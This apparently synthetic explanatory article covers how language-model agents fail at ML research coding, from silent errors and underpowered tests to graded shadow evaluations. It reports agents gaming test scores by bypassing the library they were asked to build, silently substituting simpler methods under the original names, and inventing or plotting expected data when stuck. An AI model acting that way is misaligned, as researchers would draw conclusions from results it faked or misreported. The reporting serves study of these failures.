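# How language models go wrong when they assist with machine learning research code

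## How language models take part in machine learning research

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Research in the field is mostly experimental. A researcher thinks of a way to train a model that might work better, writes code to try it, and compares the score with that of the old method. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they have become good at writing code. Researchers now use them at every step of an experiment, from the first idea to the written paper.

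Some of the mistakes that language models make in this work are easy to notice because the program crashes. Others, called *silent errors*, let the program finish and print a believable number, even though the experiment was not the one the researcher meant to run. A silent error can do more damage than a crash because people draw conclusions from the number and base their next experiment on those conclusions.

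### From a suggested fix to a finished paper

In the lightest form of assistance, a researcher pastes an error message into a chat window, the model suggests a fix, and the researcher decides whether to use it. With coding tools such as Claude Code, the model reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. In a 2025 study of its own engineers and researchers, Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that about 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were minor repairs that people say they would normally put off. During the study, the share of use for building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share for planning and designing code rose from 1% to 10%.

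A language model becomes a *research agent* when it runs in a loop with tools, so that it can edit code, launch experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. Its *scaffold* is the program around it that supplies the tools, memory, instructions and order of work. Some research agents now take on whole projects. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, describes one system, FARS, that ran continuously for 228 hours and produced 100 papers. Another, ARIS, ran more than 20 experiments overnight, cut claims from its draft that the results did not support, and raised the draft's review score from 5.0 to 7.5. The survey adds that fully automated systems do not yet consistently meet the acceptance standards of the major conferences and journals.

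A person sees less of the work further along this range. A researcher who asks for a ten-line fix can read all ten lines. FARS finished a paper every 2.3 hours, which is faster than most people could check one properly. Kong and colleagues find that, across the whole research process, AI systems often produce plausible results faster than anyone can show they are correct.

### The agent loop

A small and much-copied example of a research agent is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, released as public code in March 2026. The agent tries to find the best way to train a small language model in five minutes on a single graphics processor. Only three files matter. The agent must not change `prepare.py`, which prepares the data and computes the score. It may change anything in `train.py`, which holds the model and the training procedure. The human edits only `program.md`,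 which contains instructions in plain English.

The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It proposes a change, for example one layer fewer in the model, or a different *learning rate* (the size of the adjustment that the model makes at each training step).
2. It edits `train.py` and saves the new version.
3. It runs the script, which trains the model for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up.
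4. It reads the score.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version, and the loop starts again.

The score is *validation bits per byte*, a measure of how well the trained model predicts text that it did not train on. For a text of *B* bytes that the model reads as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

bits per byte = −(1/*B*) × Σ log₂ *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

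where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the score independent of the model's vocabulary, the set of different tokens that it knows. A model with a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, harder pieces, so an average per token would not be comparable between models with different vocabularies.

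The fixed five-minute training time serves a similar purpose. Every version trains for the same time, whatever the agent changes, and at about 12 runs an hour a researcher can expect around 100 by morning. One drawback, as Karpathy notes, is that results from different hardware are not comparable. Another is that the search selects the best model for five minutes of training on that machine, and a change that does better by fitting more training steps into five minutes may not do better over five days.

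Fortune (2026) reported that in Karpathy's two-day run, the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger (though still fairly small) model, which trained 11% faster. This speedup is better evidence that the changes help than the agent's original results, because the agent had not used the larger model to choose them.

Older tools for automatically tuning machine learning systems mostly pick from a list of options that a person has set out in advance. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, an account of using the loop on Amazon's book recommendations, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that an AutoResearch agent can rewrite any part of the training code. The agent can therefore make both improvements and mistakes that nobody listed in advance.

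### What makes a comparison valid

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts incoming emails into complaints and everything else. Its staff have labelled 10,000 old emails by hand, about half of them complaints. The company already has a classifier, and a researcher thinks a new one would do better.

The researcher first splits the emails into three sets. The classifier learns from 8,000 of them, the *training data*. It could do well on those by memorising them, so the researcher uses another 1,000, the *validation data*, to compare versions and settle choices such as the learning rate. After many such choices, the validation score is also misleadingly high, because the researcher has kept whatever happened to suit those 1,000 emails. The last 1,000, the *held-out test set*, are used only to estimate how well the finished classifier will do on new emails. If information from them gets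 into the earlier steps, which is one form of *data leakage*, the estimate becomes unreliable.

The *metric* is the number used to measure success. Here it is accuracy, the percentage of emails that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy suits this case because the two groups are about equal in size. If only one email in twenty were a complaint, a program that never labelled anything a complaint would score 95% and be useless. The *baseline* is what the new method has to beat, here the existing classifier.

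Training also involves chance. The model starts from random numbers and sees the emails in a random order, and the *random seed* is the number that fixes both. Say the researcher trains each classifier with five different seeds and gets these accuracies on the test set:

| | Five seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier | 89.9, 90.7, 90.1, 90.5, 89.8 | 90.2 |
| New classifier | 90.2, 91.3, 90.8, 91.6, 90.6 | 90.9 |

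The new classifier is ahead by 0.7 points on average. A researcher who ran each classifier only once could have seen anything from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.8. The choice of test emails adds further uncertainty. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* emails, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which is about 0.95 points for 90% accuracy on 1,000 emails. More seeds do not reduce this error, since every run uses the same 1,000 emails. The gain of 0.7 points amounts to seven emails, so the result is encouraging but far from settled.

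Suppose the new classifier differs from the old one in two ways: it uses a larger model, and it strips out the quoted text of earlier messages before reading an email. The researcher believes the stripping explains the improvement. An *ablation* tests this by removing only that step. If the larger model also averages 90.9 without the stripping, the experiment detected no benefit from the stripping, and the researcher's explanation is wrong even though the new classifier may well be better than the old one.

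A valid comparison changes only the thing being tested. Both sides get the same data, the same metric and equally careful tuning, which is easy to forget when one side is the researcher's own idea. AutoResearch ensures much of this by keeping the data, scoring code and training time fixed. But its basic loop keeps or rejects each change after a single five-minute run, and it scores hundreds of changes on the same validation data, so some of the changes it keeps will have scored well by luck.

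### Crashes and silent errors

Language models are often very good at dealing with obvious failures, such as crashes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text for context. In about two hours, Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two or three days. It helped that everybody knew something was wrong and that any proposed fix could be tested by checking whether the jobs still crashed.

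The owner of an AutoResearch run describes in an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly how the agent ran 40 experiments overnight. It kept nine changes and discarded 28, and three runs crashed. Experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping. The owner read the logs and found that the cause was a linter, a program that tidies code automatically. Each time the agent saved `train.py`, the linter changed one of the learning rates from 0.5 to 0.3 before the experiment started. The agent checked the saved version history, where the value was right, but not the file that ran. It went on proposing ideas and logging results for about four hours, and the results all looked plausible.

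The model did not introduce that error, but it failed to notice it, and nothing in the loop would have helped it do so. For next time, the owner suggests a three-line check before each experiment to confirm that the file has not changed. The story shows how easily such an error can happen, but one person's experience cannot show how common these errors are.

Models also write silent errors of their own. Kong and colleagues list code that runs but carries out the wrong algorithm among the standard weaknesses of AI-assisted research. In the email example, the loading code might cut each email off after 32 words when the researcher meant 512. The code doesn't crash, but the new classifier averages 88.9% instead of 90.9% and falls behind the baseline, so the researcher gives up on a good idea. Or the code might put copies of the same email in both the training data and the test set, raising the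 score to 94%, which looks like a discovery. An agent that keeps whatever raises the score will discard the first bug along with the good idea, but it will keep the second bug and build on it.

Software engineers catch most of their mistakes with automatic tests. A test for a function that sorts lists gives it 3, 1, 2 and checks that it returns 1, 2, 3. This works because the engineer knows the right answer beforehand. In an experiment, the researcher is still trying to find the answer, so nobody can write a test that requires the accuracy to be 90.9%. A looser test, such as one that requires an accuracy between 50% and 100%, would pass the correct run and both of the broken ones. Software testers call this the *oracle problem*, where an oracle is any source of right answers to check against.

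Tests can still cover the parts of an experiment whose right answers are known. A simple test could check that a 400-word email still has 400 words after loading, or that no email appears in both the training data and the test set. But someone has to think of a mistake before they can write a test for it. If the same model writes the code and the test, it may well misread the instructions the same way in both, and the test will pass.

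### How much research code AI writes now

AI now writes nearly all the code at some leading laboratories. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's leadership put Claude's share of the company's code at more than 90% in mid-2026, counting scripts and experimental code. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's staff judge Claude's code to be roughly as good as human code, after rating it somewhat worse in late 2025.

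How much this speeds up the research is harder to say. Anthropic's developers produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The median estimate in its March 2026 survey of 130 employees was a fourfold rise in output, which Anthropic also considers a little high, according to The Decoder. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the independent evaluator METR, notes that coding is only part of a researcher's job but calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, which is a strong assumption for research code because a line can run without crashing and still be wrong.

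METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 assessing how much AI had accelerated research and development at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers,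 where wrong results are easiest to spot, so it is a weaker guide to open-ended research.

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that humans remain involved even as AI takes over some components of the work. But the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, meaning AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. He made the remark in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since AI can do much of the work while people still set the pace by deciding what to run and what to believe.

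## Choosing the hypothesis, the data and the comparison

An experiment can go wrong before anyone writes code. Suppose an agent takes over the email classifier and wants to know whether removing quoted text helps. It makes up 100 test emails because that is quicker than collecting real ones, finds no significant improvement and drops the idea. After two more ideas fail in the same way, the agent concludes that no change to the text of the emails can help. All of its code may be correct, but the made-up emails may contain hardly any quoted text, 100 emails are too few to detect a modest improvement, and three failures are weak evidence about ideas the agent never tried.

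Most benchmarks supply the question, the data and the score, so they cannot reveal mistakes in choosing them. The most detailed evidence of these mistakes comes from an experiment in which agents received only a question and had to choose the rest.

### The shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In this method, which they call a *shadow evaluation*, the agent cannot look up or remember the answer because the papers are unpublished, and the grader has already spent months on the same question.

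The first question was whether the agent could measure and control a language model's "personas" (stable patterns of behaviour such as formality or caution) by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. Its accuracy can fall when new rows differ from the labelled examples it has seen, and nobody may notice, because the right answers for new rows often arrive late or never. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly.

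Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credit, separate GPU credit, a virtual machine and web access. The six days include a 24-hour extension, which the team granted because the agents' own AI reviewer still rated their submitted papers below acceptance. The team also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice about either research question.

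| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Model credit spent | just over a third | about 40% |

The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. The first method gave some positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after 5 hours. It also set out to show that a trained trait carries over to behaviour the training did not target. It gave up that claim after an early test found no effect, then used a lot of computing power to confirm the negative result in larger models.

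David Africa, who graded the paper, objected to the data and the measurements. The agent had picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a clear reason, and its results did not hold for a set of ten. It had trained on small collections of text that it mostly wrote itself. It then measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list, so a model trained on cheerful text could score well just by using cheerful words. The agent also failed to produce the harmful behaviours it wanted to study. Africa thought this was largely because of the home-made data, since these behaviours are hard to produce anyway. The negative result may therefore reflect the agent's data more than any property of language models.

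The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. Instead of looking for a seventh, it argued that no signal from inside the model could beat methods that ignore the model's internals, and wrote a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, the grader, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy. In Nguyen's own experience, the signals the agent had tried do not work, so the individual rejections may well have been right. But the agent was wrong to generalise from a handful of signals to every possible one.

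The agent had also made most of its test data by artificially altering real tables. It proposed its own alarm, which scored 0.76 on the artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent reported that this alarm beat two published methods, but it compared them only on artificial changes. It had also written its own version of one of the methods, D3M, although the original code was public, so the alarm may have beaten only a weaker version of D3M.

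### Why the agents got stuck

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged the standard for publishable research. They settled on a direction long before the evidence justified it.
- They responded uncreatively to problems. When a test failed or an AI reviewer objected, they narrowed the claim or added a caveat instead of designing a better experiment.
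- They did not backtrack effectively. They often adjusted details, but neither agent started again from scratch, even though both could have handed the question to a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) with no memory of the failed attempts.
- They had a poor sense of their resources. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline.
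- They drifted away from their instructions. Both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, for example, which would have led to rejection without review.

Some of these failures made others worse. The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so quick, weak tests eliminated the best ideas first. Because agents had explored too little in pilot runs, the team told them not to start writing for 48 hours. The rule did not solve the problem, and a subagent could lift it by judging that the agents had explored enough. The team disagrees about the underlying cause. Some members see a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into an early belief.

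The agents did many other things well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and reviewed the literature thoroughly enough to impress both graders. They never got stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix, although nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, meaning attempts to get a good grade with misleading results. The agents gave up attractive claims that failed their tests, and the main agents caught all five cases in which subagents had invented or misreported results.

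The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had held the earlier agents back. Unlike those agents, the new one spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. It used most of the money to try different hypotheses and had little left to test the best one on a larger scale. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. It did find a dataset with real changes, which was a clear improvement.

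Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The bug in OpenClaw reset the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The agents also had to hand in a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards negative results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary for general readers, the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI, which is that runaway progress is unlikely any time soon. These are good reasons to doubt the exact grades, but they matter less for the specific faults, such as concluding from six failed signals that all signals fail, because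 other experts can check those faults in the published reviews.

### How little a weak test tells

Both agents abandoned ideas after *underpowered* tests, which are too small to reliably detect an effect of the size that matters. For example, a researcher might compare two classifiers with true accuracies of 70% and 75% by testing each on its own 100 randomly chosen cases and applying a 5% significance test. If the classifiers were equally good, this test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time.

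The standard error of the difference between the two measured accuracies is

√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)/*n*) = √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.75 × 0.25/100) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 percentage points. The measured difference counts as significant only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, which is about 12.4 points. The true difference is 5 points, so luck has to supply the other 7.4. That happens about 12% of the time. This 12% is the test's *power*, the probability that it finds a difference of a given size when the difference is real.

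Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The number of cases that each classifier then needs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1−*p*₁) + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² = 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference is squared, so detecting one half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

Suppose the researcher thought beforehand that the new classifier was equally likely to be five points better or no better. A failed test on 100 cases should lower the probability that it is better only from 50% to about 47%, while a failed test on 1,250 cases should lower it to about 17%. An agent that drops the idea after the smaller test is discarding one that is almost as likely to work as it seemed before the test.

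Repeated failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If six ideas each gave a real five-point improvement, and an agent tested each separately on 100 cases, all six tests would fail to reach significance about 46% of the time. Only differences above 12.4 points would count as significant, so any significant improvement the researcher reported would be more than twice as large as the real one.

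Testing both classifiers on the same cases is usually more efficient. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of statistical power in language research, describes the standard method, McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two classifiers disagree. If the new classifier alone is right on 10% of cases and the old one alone on 5%, the difference is still five points, but about 470 shared cases are enough for 80% power. For the same difference, the researcher needs fewer cases when the classifiers agree more often.

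*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that underpowered experiments, single seeds and comparisons without an estimate of variation are widespread in research by agents. It warns mainly about false discoveries. The shadow evaluations show the opposite danger, where an agent trusts a small test that found no effect.

### Holding on to a weak idea

Agents also keep working on ideas long after getting results that count against them. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five highly rated conference papers from 2025 and removed the new method from each paper's code. They left the data, baselines and scoring in place and asked agents to beat the baselines. An agent using GPT-5 beat them in only 1 of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the original paper's method. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

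One of the tasks was in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. The agent announced that returns "should improve substantially", and later that its pipeline was in a "strong state". Its average score at that point was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline. The agent made each prediction after changing the code or launching a new job, without running a simple check first. In this run, Garikaparthi and colleagues had told the agent the main idea of the missing method. The idea was good, but the part of the program that should have generated extra training data never produced any. An agent that does not check its setup cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the hypothesis or from a fault in the experiment.

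Elsewhere, agents often blamed poor results on the settings or too little training, and did not question the approach. Their ideas were also less varied than their names suggested. On one task, which was to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones, more than 20 runs produced variations on a single recipe. Garikaparthi and colleagues think the baseline code often steered the agents towards such a recipe early on.

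Convenience affected the choice of data here too. For a task on materials science texts, the original researchers had collected thousands of documents and built a new dataset. The agents always resorted to rules for matching text patterns, which take much less work.

The same agent can give up on one idea too early and hold on to another too long. The Personas agent dropped its most interesting claim after one early test, then stayed with its first method for days.

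### What newer models have changed

Kirgis and colleagues planned further shadow evaluations with Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Newer models do very well on other tests of research judgement when someone else supplies the problem and the scoring method.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) let models decide which experiments to run on eight problems while a separate agent wrote the code. They compared the models with the best of at least two human experts on each problem. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks in building AI systems, describes good practice by the same model. For example, Opus 5.5 measured the starting model before choosing its training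 data, and it set in advance some of its rules for selecting versions.

The models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also put several training runs in each experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea halfway through.

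On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method and the validation data. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four problems. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare under equal conditions. Both models had to build their own test sets. Opus 4.5 mostly took cases from its own training data, and its tests often predicted the real score badly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data, which is closer to what a careful researcher would do.

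Language models are still weak at choosing between hypotheses. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, to read recent papers, propose five small experiments for each and rank them. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, choosing the experiment the model had written down first matched the favourites about as often as using its ranking. AI models did all the judging, so the study cannot show whether human researchers would rank their own ideas better.

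Newer models still fall short of what a study requires. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, wrote 135 papers on open research problems, and 120 of the papers did not meet the requirements for the method or the experimental procedure.

### Checks before the first run

The simplest check is to write down, before seeing any results, the smallest improvement that would matter. This number has to come from the purpose of the research. A company might not replace its email classifier for a gain of less than two points, while half a point could be important in a medical test. An arbitrary threshold can make a good result look like a failure. In one of Kanke's examples, agents proposed four versions of the same experiment. Three required a difference of 5 points and passed, and one required 8 points and failed, but all three AI reviewers read all four results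 as support for the hypothesis.

The researcher then uses the smallest important improvement in a power calculation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating such systems, recommends estimating the necessary sample size from a small pilot and adding a margin. If the number of test cases is fixed, the researcher can instead calculate the smallest improvement the test could detect. With 100 separate cases per method and a baseline of 70%, an improvement must be about 16 percentage points to give 80% power. The experiment isn't worth running in that form if the researcher is looking for a five-point improvement.

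The usual way to detect a smaller difference is to test more cases, but when a model's answers vary between attempts, it also helps to ask each question several times. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Neither extra answers nor a power calculation can make up for unrepresentative questions, so a result on 1,250 made-up emails may not hold for real ones.

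Before comparing a new method with a baseline, the agent should run the baseline, using the original code where possible, and confirm that it reaches its published score. It should test both methods on the same cases. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent using Fable 5 trained a small model to solve school mathematics problems. The model scored 16% on 50 problems before training and 2% on the full test afterwards. Training may have harmed the model, but the two tests differ too much to measure any harm.

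An agent that tries 20 learning rates for its own method and only the default for the baseline may be measuring the benefit of tuning rather than the benefit of the method. The Personas agent ran an equal comparison with a rival method only after its first AI review, and the result overturned its main claim. Too little tuning can also make a good idea look bad. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes agents that stopped after finding a few working solutions and never tuned them, even though they had budget left.

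Finally, the agent should write down what result would make it abandon the idea. For the email classifier, it could decide to drop the stripping step if the baseline reproduces its known score and a test with 80% power to detect a two-point gain finds no significant gain. If a weaker test found no significant gain, the agent would run a larger one before deciding, because failed tests are often inconclusive. In Kanke's study, the reviewers found the evidence informative in only half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds.

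More reasoning may reduce some of these problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, it began to make numerical predictions and list conditions for stopping a run. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty range includes no gain, and each run cost 53% more.

The shadow evaluations suggest that an agent may also forget or ignore its own conditions, so it is safer to build them into the scaffold. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Fork-and-Flush* for agents that get stuck on one approach. They found that separate runs of the same agent on the same problem settled on different approaches and then mostly refined them. On one problem, the final scores of eight runs ranged from 68 to 100.

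Their scaffold interrupts the agent at fixed points and starts four new branches. Each branch keeps the files but begins without the earlier conversation, and the agent continues from whichever branch scores best. Across 13 problems, using GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6, this raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the same total budget. Running four separate attempts and keeping the best reached only 0.54. But the method needs a reliable score to choose between branches, and neither question in the shadow evaluations had one.

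## Writing code that runs the intended experiment

A well-planned experiment can still go wrong when an agent turns the plan into code. Suppose an agent compares an email classifier with and without a step that strips out quoted text. The stripping function fails on every email and returns the text unchanged, so both versions read the same emails. They reach the same accuracy, and the agent concludes that stripping doesn't help, although it never tested this.

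Code that runs is often still wrong. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) studied 446 software projects generated by language models and found that most failures occurred after the code was already runnable.

### Partly right and completely right

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents get a whole experiment right. Its 461 tasks came from 51 papers at two leading machine learning conferences. For each task, the agent received a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. An AI judge compared the agent's design, code and conclusion with the paper's, and a separate program checked whether the code ran.

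Scores for single aspects, such as the design or the code, reached 20% to 35%, but even the best agent got everything right, with code that ran, in only 0.5% of the experiments checked. Part of this gap comes from the number of separately graded requirements, which averaged about 28 per task. An agent that met each of 28 requirements 90% of the time, independently, would meet all of them in only about 5% of tasks. At 98% per requirement, it would do so in about 57%.

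The most common fault in the code was a missing essential component, which accounted for 39.7% of the failures. For example, some agents left out mixup and label smoothing, two techniques for making a classifier more robust. A program without them can still train a classifier and print an accuracy. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 33% of the programs ran, but only 15% both ran and suited the experiment.

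These are old models, and each had at most 40 minutes per task. The conference version of *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) still gives 0.5% as its headline figure, and no scores for current models seem to have appeared. Results on later benchmarks vary widely with the task. GPT-5 beat the baselines in only 1 of 15 runs for Garikaparthi and colleagues, but with one scaffold it succeeded in 34% of six-hour runs and 49% of 12-hour runs on the research code in *DeltaML-Bench* (2026). With another scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 gamed the score in 33% of the six-hour runs and 48% of the 12-hour runs, so success rates also need to be checked for gaming.

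### Old habits from training data

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn an idea into a finished paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluation, revisions and outlines. Claude Code wrote the programs, ran them and drafted the papers. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced one of the 48 papers that a new conference for AI-written research accepted, out of 254 valid submissions.

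Trehan and Chopra found six recurring problems. The models fell back on habits from their training data, simplified methods that were hard to build, lost track of earlier decisions and declared success too soon. They also lacked practical knowledge of the field and judgement about experimental design.

In one project that used the card game Hanabi, the agent kept installing an unmaintained version of the game's software, despite instructions to search for the latest one. Even when the code used the right version, the agent would blame it for an unrelated error and switch back to the unmaintained one.

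An outdated library often causes a crash, but a habitual assumption about how data is laid out can be harder to notice. In another project, the agent loaded HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI safety, as if it had only the usual columns for prompts and responses. The agent at first ignored a separate column that held context for some of the requests. Code with this mistake can run without an error, even though those requests are incomplete.

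Trehan and Chopra responded by leaving library names out of the early plans and supplying up-to-date documentation when coding began. This only partly worked, because the agent still tended to return to the old versions after an error.

### A simpler method under the same name

*Implementation drift* happens when an agent gradually replaces the planned method with something easier. One of Trehan and Chopra's projects was about planning when outcomes depend on chance. The program was supposed to search a tree of possible moves while learning to predict where each move would lead. Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, and the job kept hitting time limits.

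Claude Code treated the slowness as a bug. It replaced the tree search with an actor-critic method, a standard approach in which one part of the program chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The new code was much faster, but its results would have provided little evidence about tree search. The script was still named `train_s_dts.py`, where "dts" stands for differentiable tree search.

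The evaluation agent noticed that the name no longer fitted, but it also called the change pragmatic and technically sound. The experiment also could not have distinguished the new method from the baseline, because the test game was so easy that both avoided nearly every disaster.

Sometimes the agent's comments show that its code departs from the intended experiment. In the Hanabi project, the agent described its code as a quick skeleton and put the heavy computation behind an optional setting. Searching the code for words such as "simplified", "placeholder" and "for now" takes seconds and would find some of these cases.

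Drift can also come from forgetting the plan. When the agents wrote baselines, they often made up new settings instead of using the planned ones. Trehan and Chopra put the settings in a single file and reminded the agents of it in every task, but the agents did not always follow those instructions either.

### Passing the tests without building the product

A good set of tests does not rule out this kind of substitution. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table for websites in a different programming framework. The agents had to deliver it as a library that other programmers could use in their own sites. They used GitHub Copilot with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

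Ma and colleagues wrote 222 tests of behaviours such as sorting and selecting rows. The tests ran on a demo page because a library has no visible effect until a page uses it. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests at any time and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

Agents without access to the tests built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 11 of the 12 runs with access, the agents passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those runs, they wrote at least one of four main functions, such as sorting, directly into the demo page, and the library's own version was missing or unused. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

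To confirm that the library code was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced it with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In a Claude run where the demo page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

With access to the tests, GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in five of six runs and Opus 4.7 in two of six. One web-programming task cannot show how common this behaviour is, and Ma and colleagues leave open whether the agents were gaming the tests or failed to see the problem. In machine learning, an agent could similarly add a component that never affects a prediction, and the component could get the credit for an accuracy gain that came from a better learning rate. Replacing the component with a function that does nothing would expose the mistake, because every prediction would stay the same.

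### Placeholder data

Programmers often use made-up data to check that a program runs before the real data are ready, but the made-up data may stay in the final experiment.

One of Trehan and Chopra's projects needed Dreamer, an existing reinforcement learning method, as its baseline. The agent rewrote Dreamer in a more familiar framework and passed it zeros in place of the rewards from the game, so the part of the program that estimates future rewards had nothing to learn. Other parts still learned to predict the surroundings, so the training seemed to be making some progress. The baseline performed 95% below its known level, but the system went ahead with the comparison.

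Agents also invent data when they get stuck. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, a 2025 account of using agents to study how neural networks work, describes agents that generated synthetic data when they could not fix a bug. In one example, an agent could not download a dataset, so it plotted the trend it expected. Goodfire's agents also tended to accept results that were too good to be true, such as 100% accuracy.

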